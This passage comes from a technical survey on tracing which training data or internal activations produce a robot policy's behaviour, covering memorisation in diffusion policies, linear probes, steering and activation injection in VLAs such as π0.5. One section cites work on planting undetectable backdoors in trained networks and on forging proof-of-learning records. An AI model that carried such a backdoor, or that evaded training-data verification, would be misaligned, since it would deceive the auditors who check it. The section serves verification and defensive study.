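CUPID's single total per demonstration can also hide which behaviour the demonstration supports. Suppose two rollouts both succeed. Demonstration A has an influence of 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and demonstration B has the reverse. Both total 2, although A supports one way of doing the task and B another. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate values in a table with a row for each rollout and a column for each demonstration. It uses the table to choose simulated demonstrations that complement each other, and reports gains over training with the full set of 65, 35 and 80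 percentage points on three real-robot tasks. An engineer could also read a rollout's row to see which demonstrations made that rollout more likely.

The main evidence for these methods is that policies do better after retraining on the selected data. This supports the methods' rankings of large groups of demonstrations much more than the score they give any single one. Anyone who suspects that one demonstration caused an accident should remove it, along with any similar ones, and retrain before blaming it.

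### Thirty cups, a cat and a dog

A simpler way to find the source of a memorised movement is to compare what the robot does with every movement in the training data. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, did this for a *diffusion policy*, a network that produces a chunk of movements by denoising, as π0.5 does. Such policies often have over 100 million weights but train on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. They tend to work best when trained until they overfit, meaning that their error on unseen examples has started to rise. He, Liu and colleagues suspected that the networks simply memorise the demonstrated movements.

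The researchers trained a policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each of 30 evenly spaced positions, and left an empty square in the middle of the workspace. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. After confirming that it could reproduce the 30 demonstrations, they tested it in four new conditions.

| Condition | What they expected from a policy that adapts its movements |
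|---|---|
| Cup between the training positions | A blend of the neighbouring movements |
| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | Some blending, less accurate in the middle |
| Cup moved gradually out of the fixed camera's view | Movements that get steadily worse |
| Unfamiliar objects, changed lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog in place of the fixed camera's image | Worse movements, and erratic ones for the cat and dog |

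In all four conditions, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of the training movements. With the cup between training positions, the movement closely matched that of a neighbouring position. With the cat and the dog, the policy still produced a movement from the training data.

To measure this, He and colleagues defined a similarity score:

S = 1 − (distance from the output to the nearest training movement) ÷ (distance between the two nearest training movements)

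Each distance is an average over matching points along the two movements. Suppose the two training movements nearest the output are 40 mm apart. An output 2 mm from the nearest scores 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, and one halfway between them scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. The score also depends on the spacing, so if the training movements were 4 mm apart, an output 2 mm from the nearest would score 0.5.

A high score means the policy replayed a training movement, but not necessarily the right one. In the distractor tests, the policy chose the wrong movement in two of seven scenes, even though the cup stayed at a training position. With very unfamiliar images, it tended to fall back on the same one or two movements.

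When the cup stands where it stood in training, a high score is weak evidence of memorisation, because the recorded movement is correct and even a policy that adapts perfectly should score close to 1. The tests with the cup between training positions are stronger evidence, since blending would have been the better response there. In the cat and dog tests, He and colleagues replaced only the fixed camera's image, so the wrist camera may still have helped the policy to choose.

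The experiment also makes tests from outside harder to interpret. A gripper that opens wider than a cup can be slightly off and still grasp it, so a policy may pick up cups in many new positions by choosing among 30 stored movements. To detect this, an engineer could shift the cup a few millimetres at a time and measure where the gripper closes. If the policy is choosing among stored movements, that point should stay the same for several shifts and then jump.

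### Replacing the network with a lookup table

If a diffusion policy only looks up stored movements, a much simpler program should be able to do the same job. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A small network converts the two camera images and the arm's position into a short list of numbers. The program finds the training frame with the most similar list and plays the movement that followed that frame in the demonstration. If even the closest match is too different, the program flags the scene as unfamiliar, and the robot can do something safe instead.

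| | Diffusion policy | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5.3 GB | 45.5 MB |
| Time to choose a movement | about 2.65 s | about 0.009 s |

The lookup table is about 300 times faster than the diffusion policy and uses less than 1% of the memory. With the cup in the training positions, a version of the table succeeded as reliably as the policy.

It also makes tracing easy, because each stored entry includes its demonstration and frame numbers. If the arm slows halfway to the tray, an engineer can look up the recording it is replaying and watch the operator slow down. She still can't tell why the small network matched two scenes.

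Equal performance doesn't prove that the diffusion policy works the same way. The direct evidence for memorisation is the close match between its movements and the training data.

### Memorisation with more data

He and colleagues restrict their claim to small datasets, and say it is uncertain whether the lookup table would do as well with larger ones. To show why, they trained a network with about 9.5 million weights on points from the outline of a star. It reproduced little beyond the training points when given 20 of them, but learned the whole outline when given 100,000. In similar tests with other shapes, the network sometimes filled in short gaps between neighbouring points even when trained on few points, so memorisation was a matter of degree.

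A later paper, *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), reached a more mixed result. It compared the policies' actions with the nearest training action and, as a control, did the same with fresh actions from the demonstrator. In conditions from the training data, the policies' actions often fell within a small tolerance of a training action, while almost none of the fresh ones did, so the close matches can't be explained by the task allowing only one solution. In conditions that the policies had not seen in training, close matches became less common and the policies generalised, which shows that the same policy can replay a movement in some conditions and adapt it in others.

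In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) explain the success of diffusion-type policies differently. They conclude from 28 benchmarks that the most important factor is the combination of added randomness and a step-by-step calculation supervised during training. Their explanation is still compatible with memorisation, because a network could use those steps to arrive at a stored movement.

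The cup experiment covered one task and one arm, with a single demonstration for each position. It shows that a policy with many weights and few demonstrations can rely mostly on memorisation. An engineer has to repeat the comparison for a VLA trained on thousands of hours of varied data, and even a close match between movements won't show whether the features inside the network are memorised too.

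### When the teacher is a program

Demonstrations can come from programs as well as people. The expert demonstrations that Dass and colleagues used for their 50 simulated tasks came from scripted policies, which are hand-written programs.

Suppose a script steers the cup-carrying arm through 1,000 demonstrations and slows it whenever a person is within one metre. The company then trains a network on the recordings and ships it in the robot without the script. We can apply the definition of "learned" by comparing this arm with one that runs the script directly.

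| Change | Arm running the script | Arm running the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the script from one metre to two | Slows at two metres | Still slows at about one metre |
| Edit the script, record new demonstrations and retrain | Slows at two metres | Slows at about two metres |
| Remove the demonstrations with people and retrain | Still slows at one metre | Probably stops slowing |

The network's slowing therefore counts as learned, but a person wrote the rule that produced the training data. An influence function would give hundreds of demonstrations similar scores, because none is more responsible than the rest. The engineer could trace the slowing to that rule only if somebody had recorded how the demonstrations were made.

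The copy may also differ from the original. If people in the recordings always stood either half a metre or three metres away, the network could switch at any distance in between and still reproduce every demonstration. If a warning lamp came on whenever the script slowed the arm, the network might respond to the lamp instead of the person. An assessor who has approved the script therefore has to test the network separately.

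Behaviour learned from scripted demonstrations is easier to fix than behaviour learned from human ones, though. The engineer can change one number in the script, generate another 1,000 recordings without any operators, and retrain.

### Proving which data produced the weights

An engineer who traces a behaviour through the training data has to trust that she received the data the network was actually trained on. After an accident, a manufacturer might hand over a cleaned-up version, and testing the robot won't necessarily expose this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

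Jia, Yaghini and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that developers keep evidence of the training itself, originally to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. The two rarely match exactly, because processors introduce tiny rounding differences. If training took 100,000 steps and the developer saved a copy every 100, repeating ten of the 1,000 stretches would take 1% of the original computation.

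Such records turned out to be easier to forge than the team had hoped. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several members of the original team, presented forgeries that took little computation and worked across different settings of the check. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

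*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways to check the data a developer claims to have used. One check uses a mild form of memorisation. A network temporarily does better on examples it has just trained on, so its error on them should dip in the next saved copy. If the error on a supposed training example doesn't dip, the developer may not have trained the network on that example. The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers used in training. Together, these checks caught all the attacks then known from research on Proof-of-Learning.

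Spot checks can still miss small changes. A verifier who repeats ten of 1,000 stretches at random has a 1% chance of picking any particular one, and a few extra demonstrations might fit into a single stretch. Both teams also worked with image or text networks, whose data usually exists before training starts. A robot company makes many of its own recordings. Even if it proves that a network trained on a recording, that proof doesn't show whether a person or a script was steering the arm.

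## Reading and replacing a network's internal activity

An engineer who has no demonstrations, or lacks the resources to retrain the network, can still examine the finished one. She can record its activations while the robot works and look for information in them, such as whether a person is nearby. She can also change the activations and see whether the robot moves differently, which gives better evidence of what causes a behaviour than recording alone.

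### Linear probes

A *probe* is a small model that an engineer trains to read one piece of information from a network's activations, while the network itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For yes-or-no questions, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, write it as

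ŷ = σ(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a probe for "person nearby" has the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −0.5. If the activations are 1.0 and 0.3, the sum is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, which σ converts to 0.77, a fairly confident yes. If they are 0.2 and 0.6, the sum is −0.7 and the result is 0.33, so the answer is no.

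To train a probe, the engineer needs recorded activations labelled with the right answers. Labelling is easy in a simulator, which tracks every object's position. Lu and colleagues used ten LIBERO tasks in which OpenVLA picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. They recorded five successful rollouts of each task and trained two probes at each of 33 layers. One probe predicted the relations between objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate. The other predicted the state of the action, such as whether the gripper was holding the bowl and which object the arm should move towards next. On rollouts not used for training, accuracy was above 90% for most layers.

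This result is weaker than it sounds, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Everything except the two bowls stood in the same place in every task, and the arm always carried one bowl to the plate, so many of the labels hardly varied. The team dropped labels that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the frames. But if a label is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time, so a probe's accuracy means little unless it beats the best constant answer. The team also did not find the pattern they had expected, with object relations in early layers and action states in later ones, and they suspect that the task was too easy to reveal it.

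A more complicated probe could work out an answer that the network itself never computed. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) therefore ran 48 tests comparing how well linear probes and small neural networks could read changes in the robot's surroundings. The small networks never did significantly better, which suggests the information was already in a simple form. It was easiest to read in the middle layers.

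Buurmeijer and colleagues trained probes to read numerical values from the internal activity of four VLAs. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. The gripper's position scored between 0.81 and 1.00 and its orientation between 0.53 and 0.99, but the robot's upcoming movement scored well below both. If a model receives the arm's measured position as an input, a probe for position may only recover that input. OpenVLA received one image and no measurements, so the position must have come from the image. In an earlier workshop abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues had reported that upcoming movements were hard to read in OpenVLA and easy to read in π0.5. In the revised paper, the gap between simulated and real recordings is larger than any gap between designs.

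Probes may also be useful for warning of problems. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses them to monitor a VLA while it runs. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained a probe to read the direction of movement from π0.5's action expert. The probe's confidence predicted failure better than their other signals. They also trained probes on random labels for comparison, and found that meaningful labels were important for the signal.

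### Information that the robot doesn't use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the cup-carrying arm has learned to slow down when a warning lamp lights. The camera also shows the person who triggered the lamp, so a probe may read "person nearby" from the activations with 99% accuracy. If somebody covers the lamp, the arm no longer slows, even though the probe is still as accurate.

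Grant and colleagues found a gap between what a network encodes and what it does. They gave five VLAs correct, empty, negated and otherwise altered instructions, and trained probes to recognise the type of instruction from the activations. In the late layers of all five, the probes were right more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 rollouts, compared with 86.7% with the normal instruction. The three-rollout difference is probably due to chance, but the negation clearly didn't stop the robot. The probes' accuracy is less surprising than it seems, because a probe can recognise a negated instruction from any trace of the word "don't", whether or not the network has processed its meaning.

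The models do not ignore language altogether. Grant and colleagues compared success rates with the correct instruction and without any instruction.

| Model | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, no instruction | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
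| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

In the object tasks, the scene usually makes it clear what to do. The goal tasks share one scene in which the robot could do several things, and the models mostly failed them without an instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that language matters when the scene leaves the task open. SmolVLA fits this pattern less well, since without an instruction it failed all 500 rollouts even on the object tasks.

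The content of an instruction may matter less than its presence. When the team changed the object's name in π0.5's instructions but kept the scene the same, the gripper's final position didn't change significantly in any of three groups of tasks. One group had only 60 rollouts, so the team could have missed a moderate effect there.

Researchers can test whether a network needs the information that a probe reads by removing that information from the network's activations. Grant and colleagues removed the directions used by probes that predicted π0.5's movements, and the robot failed. If removing the same number of random directions leaves the robot working, the failure is good evidence that the network needs that information.

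### Blocking the network's connections

Another way to find out what a network uses is to cut off one of its sources of information. In a transformer, each position in the input takes in information from other positions through an operation called *attention*. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between some positions in π0.5 and OpenVLA. They ran 200 rollouts for each group of tasks, including LIBERO's goal tasks and a set of ten longer tasks.

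| What they blocked | π0.5, goal | π0.5, longer | OpenVLA, goal | OpenVLA, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 93.5% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
| From the text to the actions | 96.5% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| From the image to the actions | 4.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Between the image and the text | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between the image and the text, and from the text to the actions | 10.5% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

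On the goal tasks, π0.5 did just as well when the part that produces its actions had no direct access to the text, but success fell to 11.5% when the image and text positions could not exchange information earlier on. The instruction probably affected the actions indirectly, by changing how π0.5 represented the image. An engineer who ran only the first test could wrongly conclude that the instruction was irrelevant.

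On the longer tasks, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced π0.5's success to zero, but when Shi and colleagues also blocked the direct path from the text to the actions, success rose to 71.5%. The network did better with less information, so missing information can't fully explain the zero. The first intervention must also have produced activations that the rest of the network couldn't handle. Any method that changes activations can cause this kind of failure, so a robot's failure after such a change is weak evidence about what the missing information was for.

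### Steering a robot through its activations

Steering means changing activations during a rollout to change the behaviour in a chosen way. It is stronger evidence than a breakdown because the researcher predicts a particular change, such as a lower lift, and checks whether it happens.

Häon and colleagues, who translated activations into words, steered π0 and OpenVLA without retraining them. They changed activations in the feedforward part of the transformer layers, which processes each position separately. Their physical robot was a UR5 arm. According to Grant and colleagues, the intervention changed the robot's speed and how high it lifted.

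Buurmeijer and colleagues use a linear probe to calculate the smallest change that will bring its reading into a chosen range. If the reading ŷ is outside the range, they add

u = (target − ŷ) × W ÷ ‖W‖²

to the activations, where W holds the probe's weights and ‖W‖² is the sum of their squares. Suppose a probe with the weights 3 and 4 predicts that the arm will lift a cup by 0.30 metres, and the chosen limit is 0.10. The program adds −0.20 × 3 ÷ 25 = −0.024 to the first activation and −0.20 × 4 ÷ 25 = −0.032 to the second. The probe's reading then falls by exactly 0.20. If it was already below the limit, the program adds nothing.

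The formula guarantees the probe's reading but not the arm's movements, so the team tested the robot's behaviour in rollouts of π0.5. They trained probes on the outcomes they wanted to influence, such as where the gripper would grasp a mug. The table gives the share of rollouts in which the robot made the preferred choice. The wine bottle test had 100 rollouts in simulation, and each of the others had 50 on a physical arm.

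| Preferred choice | Unchanged | Reworded instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle, not its rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

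The probe-based method added only about 1% to the computing time. The increases are large enough to show that the chosen directions in the activations can influence the choice, but they don't show that π0.5 normally makes the choice through those directions.

Even without steering, the policy took the mug by its handle in 7 of 50 rollouts, and the team reused these rollouts to train the probe. The results therefore show that steering can make a learned behaviour more common, but not that it can create one the robot never learned.

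If a company shipped a robot with this kind of steering, its behaviour would be partly programmed, because a person would have set the limit of 0.10 metres, even though the limit acts inside the network. A log of the network's final output would not show the effect of the steering, so the robot would also have to record what the steering program added at each step.

### Injecting one task's activations into another

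*Activation injection* is more drastic than steering because it replaces activations instead of adjusting them. Grant and colleagues used it to test whether a robot's activations represent a task, such as picking up the bowl, or a movement to a particular place. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the robot successfully on task A and record the activations at the chosen layers throughout.
2. Set up the scene for task B and give the robot the instruction for task B.
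3. At every step, overwrite the activations at those layers with the ones from the same step of task A, and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Compare the robot's movements with those in ordinary rollouts of A and B.

The third step is

H_t^(B,ℓ) ← H_t^(A,ℓ)

where H is the set of activations, t is the time step and ℓ is each chosen layer. In π0.5, the team overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at all 50 positions in the chunk of movements. They reasoned that if the activations represented the task, the robot should use scene B to find the right object. If the activations represented coordinates, it should follow the old path.

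To measure which path the arm followed, Grant and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two movements in the same direction, 0 for movements at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They calculated

Δ_t = cos(injected movement, A's movement) − cos(injected movement, B's movement)

and treated values between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties. The *override rate* is the share of the remaining cases in which Δ_t is positive, meaning that the arm moved more like A. For example, suppose A moves left, B moves forward, and the injected arm moves 0.8 units left and 0.6 forward. The cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so Δ_t is 0.2 and this counts as an override, although the arm is moving diagonally.

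| Model | Rollouts | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7%, by another measure | 0.0% |

Leaving out ties makes no difference for π0.5, where only 0.3% of the steps were ties. For X-VLA, 60% were ties, and including them lowers its rate from the highest in the table to below 50%. The drop to 6.7% for GR00T N1.5 has a different cause. That figure comes from 180 rollouts in which the team compared the gripper's actual velocity instead of the commanded actions, and only 5.6% of those cases were ties. The result for GR00T N1.5 therefore depends heavily on what the researchers compare.

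SmolVLA's 52.1% override rate averages two quite different results. When the team injected activations into the action expert, the rate was 78.6%, and the arm tended to reach for the wrong place. When they injected them into the vision-language part, the rate was 25.6%, and the arm tended to stall until time ran out. The software let them replace only part of what each SmolVLA layer passes on, so the rates may be lower because the intervention was weaker, rather than because SmolVLA adapts better.

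To check whether any large disturbance could push the robot into a familiar movement, Grant and colleagues injected random numbers of the same overall size into the same layers of π0.5. In 200 rollouts, the movement was closer to task A's in 45.5% of cases, about what chance would produce. Success at task B fell from 95% to 30% in one group of tasks and from 92% to 0% in another. Random numbers can therefore stop the robot from doing task B, but only the recorded activations make it move as in task A.

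### The same test on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They trained π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and without injection it succeeded in 160 of 210 rollouts. They then recorded its activations during two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, and injected the activations from each task while instructing it to do the other. The table shows the number of rollouts in which the arm carried out the injected task.

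| What they injected | Block task injected, instruction for the toy | Toy task injected, instruction for the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random numbers of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight rollouts that didn't count for the toy, the arm also reached for the toy first and did something else only after failing to grip it.

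The team then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. With the recorded activity injected, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there in all 50 rollouts. When the researchers had swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but with the colours wrong. Without injection, the same policy reached the moved object.

### Was the replay forced?

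Grant and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a "coordinate-bound motor program", a learned routine tied to fixed positions in the workspace, which the network replays whatever the scene looks like. But the way they injected the activations could produce the same results even in a policy that adapts to the scene. They overwrote the last layers of the action expert, and the computation after those layers receives no input from the camera or the instruction.

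An appendix to the paper confirms this. When the team overwrote both layers and also reused the starting noise from task A, π0.5 produced exactly the recorded movement. They reused the noise in the tests on the physical arm, so until the recording ended, the arm could only repeat the old commands. We should therefore expect the arm to go to the old position every time, as it did 50 times out of 50.

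Suppose a hand-written planner finds a cup with a camera and calculates a path to it. An engineer records the planner's output while the cup is on the left, moves the cup to the right, and sends the recording to the motors. The arm will go left every time, even though the planner can still find the cup. Similarly, π0.5 reached the moved object without injection, so it could adapt to at least this change. Grant and colleagues attribute the fixed coordinates to the injected program rather than to the policy as a whole.

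In the simulated tests, the team didn't reuse the starting noise, which made the replay less exact. π0.5 gets from noise to a movement by adding up predicted changes. If it started from 0.90 and ended at a speed of 0.30, the recorded changes add up to −0.60. If it starts from 0.50 in the new rollout, the same changes lead to −0.10:

final movement = recorded movement + (new noise − old noise)

In two tests, the resulting errors were 2.18 and 3.73, while the recorded action's size was only 1.03. This probably helps explain why the simulated arm didn't follow task A very closely. In a separate set of 35 rollouts with full injection, the average cosine similarity was 0.551 with A and 0.147 with B. An override rate of 99.6% therefore means that π0.5 almost always moved more like A than like B, but it doesn't show that π0.5 reproduced A's movements.

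Grant and colleagues also shuffled the recorded activations of task A before injecting them, and the override rate was still 87.0%, compared with 100% in the original order. Shuffled steps no longer describe a path, so the measure must largely reflect the general direction of the movements. In a stricter test, the team compared the shapes of whole paths in 338 rollouts. The path was closer to A's in 87.0% of them, but in only 45.8% of the 24 that involved the longest tasks.

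Grant and colleagues also tried reducing the training data. After fine-tuning on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations, π0.5 followed the injected task in all 54 rollouts each time. They take this as a sign that the fixed coordinates don't come from a shortage of demonstrations. But if overwriting the last layers forces a replay, the rate should be close to 100% for any amount of data, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

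Their test with weaker injections supports their reading better. They mixed the recorded activations with those the network was computing for the scene in front of it. When the recording made up a quarter of the mixture, 4 of 35 rollouts followed task A, and when it made up half, 34 of 35 did. At half strength, information about scene B could still get through, so the injection alone didn't determine the movement. But once the arm starts to leave B's path, the images also become less familiar to the network, which may have weakened the network's own contribution.

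Changing activations earlier in the network is more informative, because the later layers still have to calculate the movement. Grant and colleagues did this in the vision-language part of π0.5. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added a direction to the activations at an early layer. They had calculated this direction from rollouts with the real instruction. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 12 of 150 without the added direction and 6 of 150 with a random one. This is good evidence that the early layers represent which task to do. Moving the object during the same test would show whether the later layers find it or send the arm to its old position.

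Independent evidence still indicates that π0.5 depends too much on where objects usually stand. In LIBERO-PRO, its success rate falls sharply when objects are moved, even though its activations are left alone. Grant and colleagues also found a task in which it failed on all of 25 consecutive starting layouts but succeeded on 23 and 20 layouts in two neighbouring groups of 25. These results show that the policy is brittle, but not that it contains a stored routine. The team notes that it hasn't tested whether the coordinates are absolute or relative to the rest of the scene, which would require moving the whole scene together.

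### A learned movement that looks programmed

By the definition based on training data, the injected arm's movement is learned, because it came from a network trained on demonstrations. If the operators had put the toy somewhere else, the network would have produced a different recording. But somebody who watched the arm close its gripper on empty air 50 times would probably conclude, wrongly, that a programmer had typed in the coordinates.

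The researchers' code made the arm repeat the path by overwriting the network's activations at every step. The arm's inflexibility in this experiment is therefore partly programmed, even though the path isn't. An engineer could stop the replay by switching off that code, but the code doesn't contain the toy's coordinates.

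## Sorting a network's features into general and memorised

A probe can only find information that an engineer has thought to look for and can label. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of entries, called *features*, and rewrites activations as a combination of a few of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) sorted the features of two VLAs into general and memorised. General features respond to the same kind of event, such as any grasp, in many recordings. Memorised features respond only to a particular episode, scene or narrow variant of a task.

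### Training a sparse autoencoder

Swann and colleagues recorded activations while π0.5 and OpenVLA processed demonstrations, so they didn't have to run a robot. At each moment, a layer in π0.5's vision-language part produces 2,048 numbers for each of several hundred positions, most of which are patches of the camera images. The team averaged these numbers across positions to get one list of 2,048 numbers, x, then centred and scaled it. Training repeats four steps.

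1. Multiply x by a table of weights, W_enc, to get one number for each feature.
2. Keep the 100 largest numbers and set the rest to zero, along with any negative ones. The result is the sparse code, z.
3. Multiply each feature's number by that feature's direction, and add up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂.
4. Adjust the weights and directions to reduce the loss.

In symbols,

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x)) and x̂ = W_dec z

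loss = ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ C + (1/32) × auxiliary error

TopK keeps the largest numbers, ReLU replaces negative ones with zero, W_dec holds the directions, and C is a constant based on how much the activations vary. The auxiliary error measures how badly long-inactive features reconstruct what x̂ missed. Reducing this error brings some of those features back into use.

In the earlier two-neuron example, the direction for a person was (1, 0) and the direction for a cup was (−0.5, 0.87), so a scene with both gave the activations (0.5, 0.87). If the sparse code is 0.9 for the person and 1 for the cup, the reconstruction is (0.4, 0.87), and the squared error is 0.01.

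Swann and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that a feature need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. They inspected 120 randomly chosen features and could match the activity of 95 to an identifiable event or view. SAEs trained from different random starting weights produced similar leading features, so these aren't accidents of a single training run. This doesn't prove that the robot's network learned them, since SAEs can produce plausible features even from networks with random weights. A comparison with an image encoder that had never processed robot data is more informative. Its features lacked the short bursts of activity at grasps and placements, which suggests that those bursts came from robot training.

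### Four measures of a feature

Swann and colleagues calculated four statistics for every feature:

- *Episode coverage*, c, is the share of recordings in which the feature is active at least once.
- *Mean onset count*, ō, is how often the feature switches on in a recording, averaged over the recordings in which it is active.
- *Mean peak activation*, ā, is the feature's highest value in each of those recordings, averaged in the same way.
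- *Relative run length*, ℓ, is how long the feature stays on each time, as a share of the recording.

Suppose a feature is active in three out of four recordings, each 100 steps long. It switches on twice per recording, for five steps each time, and its peaks average 0.5. Then c is 0.75, ō is 2, ā is 0.5 and ℓ is 0.05. One of the team's general features behaves similarly. It switches on when the gripper grasps an object and again when the gripper places it, which happens twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Memorised features tend to stay on for much of a recording and appear in few others.

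Some features fall between general and memorised. One responds most strongly to a robot grasping chess pieces in a particular office, but also weakly to chessboards elsewhere.

### From 30 labels to thousands of features

The team labelled 30 features by hand, 15 general and 15 memorised, and fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. For LIBERO, the result was

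P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89ō + 1.80c + 0.52ā − 0.36ℓ)

where σ is the same function as in the linear probe. The table applies the formula to the invented grasp feature above and to an invented feature that stays on for most of a few recordings of one scene.

| | Coefficient | Grasp feature | Contribution | Scene feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −4.20 | | −4.20 | | −4.20 |
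| Onset count | 1.89 | 2 | 3.78 | 1 | 1.89 |
| Coverage | 1.80 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Peak activation | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Run length | −0.36 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.8 | −0.29 |
| Sum | | | 1.17 | | −2.30 |
| P(general) | | | 0.76 | | 0.09 |

The grasp feature therefore counts as general and the scene feature as memorised.

The team left out each of the 30 labelled LIBERO features in turn and predicted its class from the other 29, and all 30 predictions were correct. However, the labellers had excluded ambiguous features, and their criteria for a label already included coverage and onset count. The test therefore shows that the formula reproduces the labellers' rules in clear cases, but not that it classifies ambiguous features correctly.

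The formula can also misclassify general features as memorised when they respond to events that happen once per recording. With one onset and a coverage of 1, the first three terms add up to −0.51, so such a feature counts as general only if its peak activation is about 1 or higher. Swann and colleagues found one such feature, which is active at the start of 73% of LIBERO recordings, apparently because the arm is in its home position. Its peak averages only 0.037, and the formula gives it a 0.27 probability of being general. In DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots in many different places, they found a feature for grasping lids of all kinds. It also counts as memorised, because most recordings don't involve a lid.

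### Nearly all features count as memorised

The team applied the classifier to several layers of each model. For π0.5, the table covers four layers of the vision-language part.

| Model and recordings | Features | General | Memorised | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 6,987 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 5,930 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO goal tasks | 9,389 | 42 | 9,347 | 99.55% |

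Every feature in the table, whether general or memorised, was learned by a trained network, so the sorting doesn't show whether a person wrote a rule. If the cup-carrying arm has a general feature for "person nearby", its response to people may be flexible, but the network could have learned that feature from demonstrations given by people or generated by a script. A speed limit written outside the network wouldn't appear among the features. The classification describes how flexible the features are, which may differ from how flexible the robot's movements are. For example, a feature that recognises one particular kitchen counts as memorised, although the robot may use it to adjust to that kitchen.

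Swann and colleagues recommend comparing the shares with one another rather than taking them at face value. They conclude that larger and more varied training data produces more general features. The DROID sample contains 1,545 different instructions, compared with 40 tasks in LIBERO, so this is plausible, but the two rows for π0.5 come from different classifiers. For DROID, the formula is

P(general) = σ(−1.78 + 0.74ō + 2.36c + 0.35ā − 1.04ℓ)

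Suppose a feature has 1.5 onsets per recording, a coverage of 0.4, and a peak activation and run length of 0.1 each. It scores 0.35 under the LIBERO formula and 0.55 under the DROID formula, so it would be classed as memorised in LIBERO and general in DROID. One reason to use separate formulas is that appearing in 40% of very varied recordings is stronger evidence of generality than appearing in 40% of similar ones. Still, part of the gap between 97.4% and 89.2% may come from the formulas.

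The OpenVLA figure has a different problem. The paper's appendix names a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's spatial tasks, but the recordings came from the goal tasks. If both details are correct, some of the difference between OpenVLA and π0.5 may come from testing OpenVLA on tasks it wasn't fine-tuned for.

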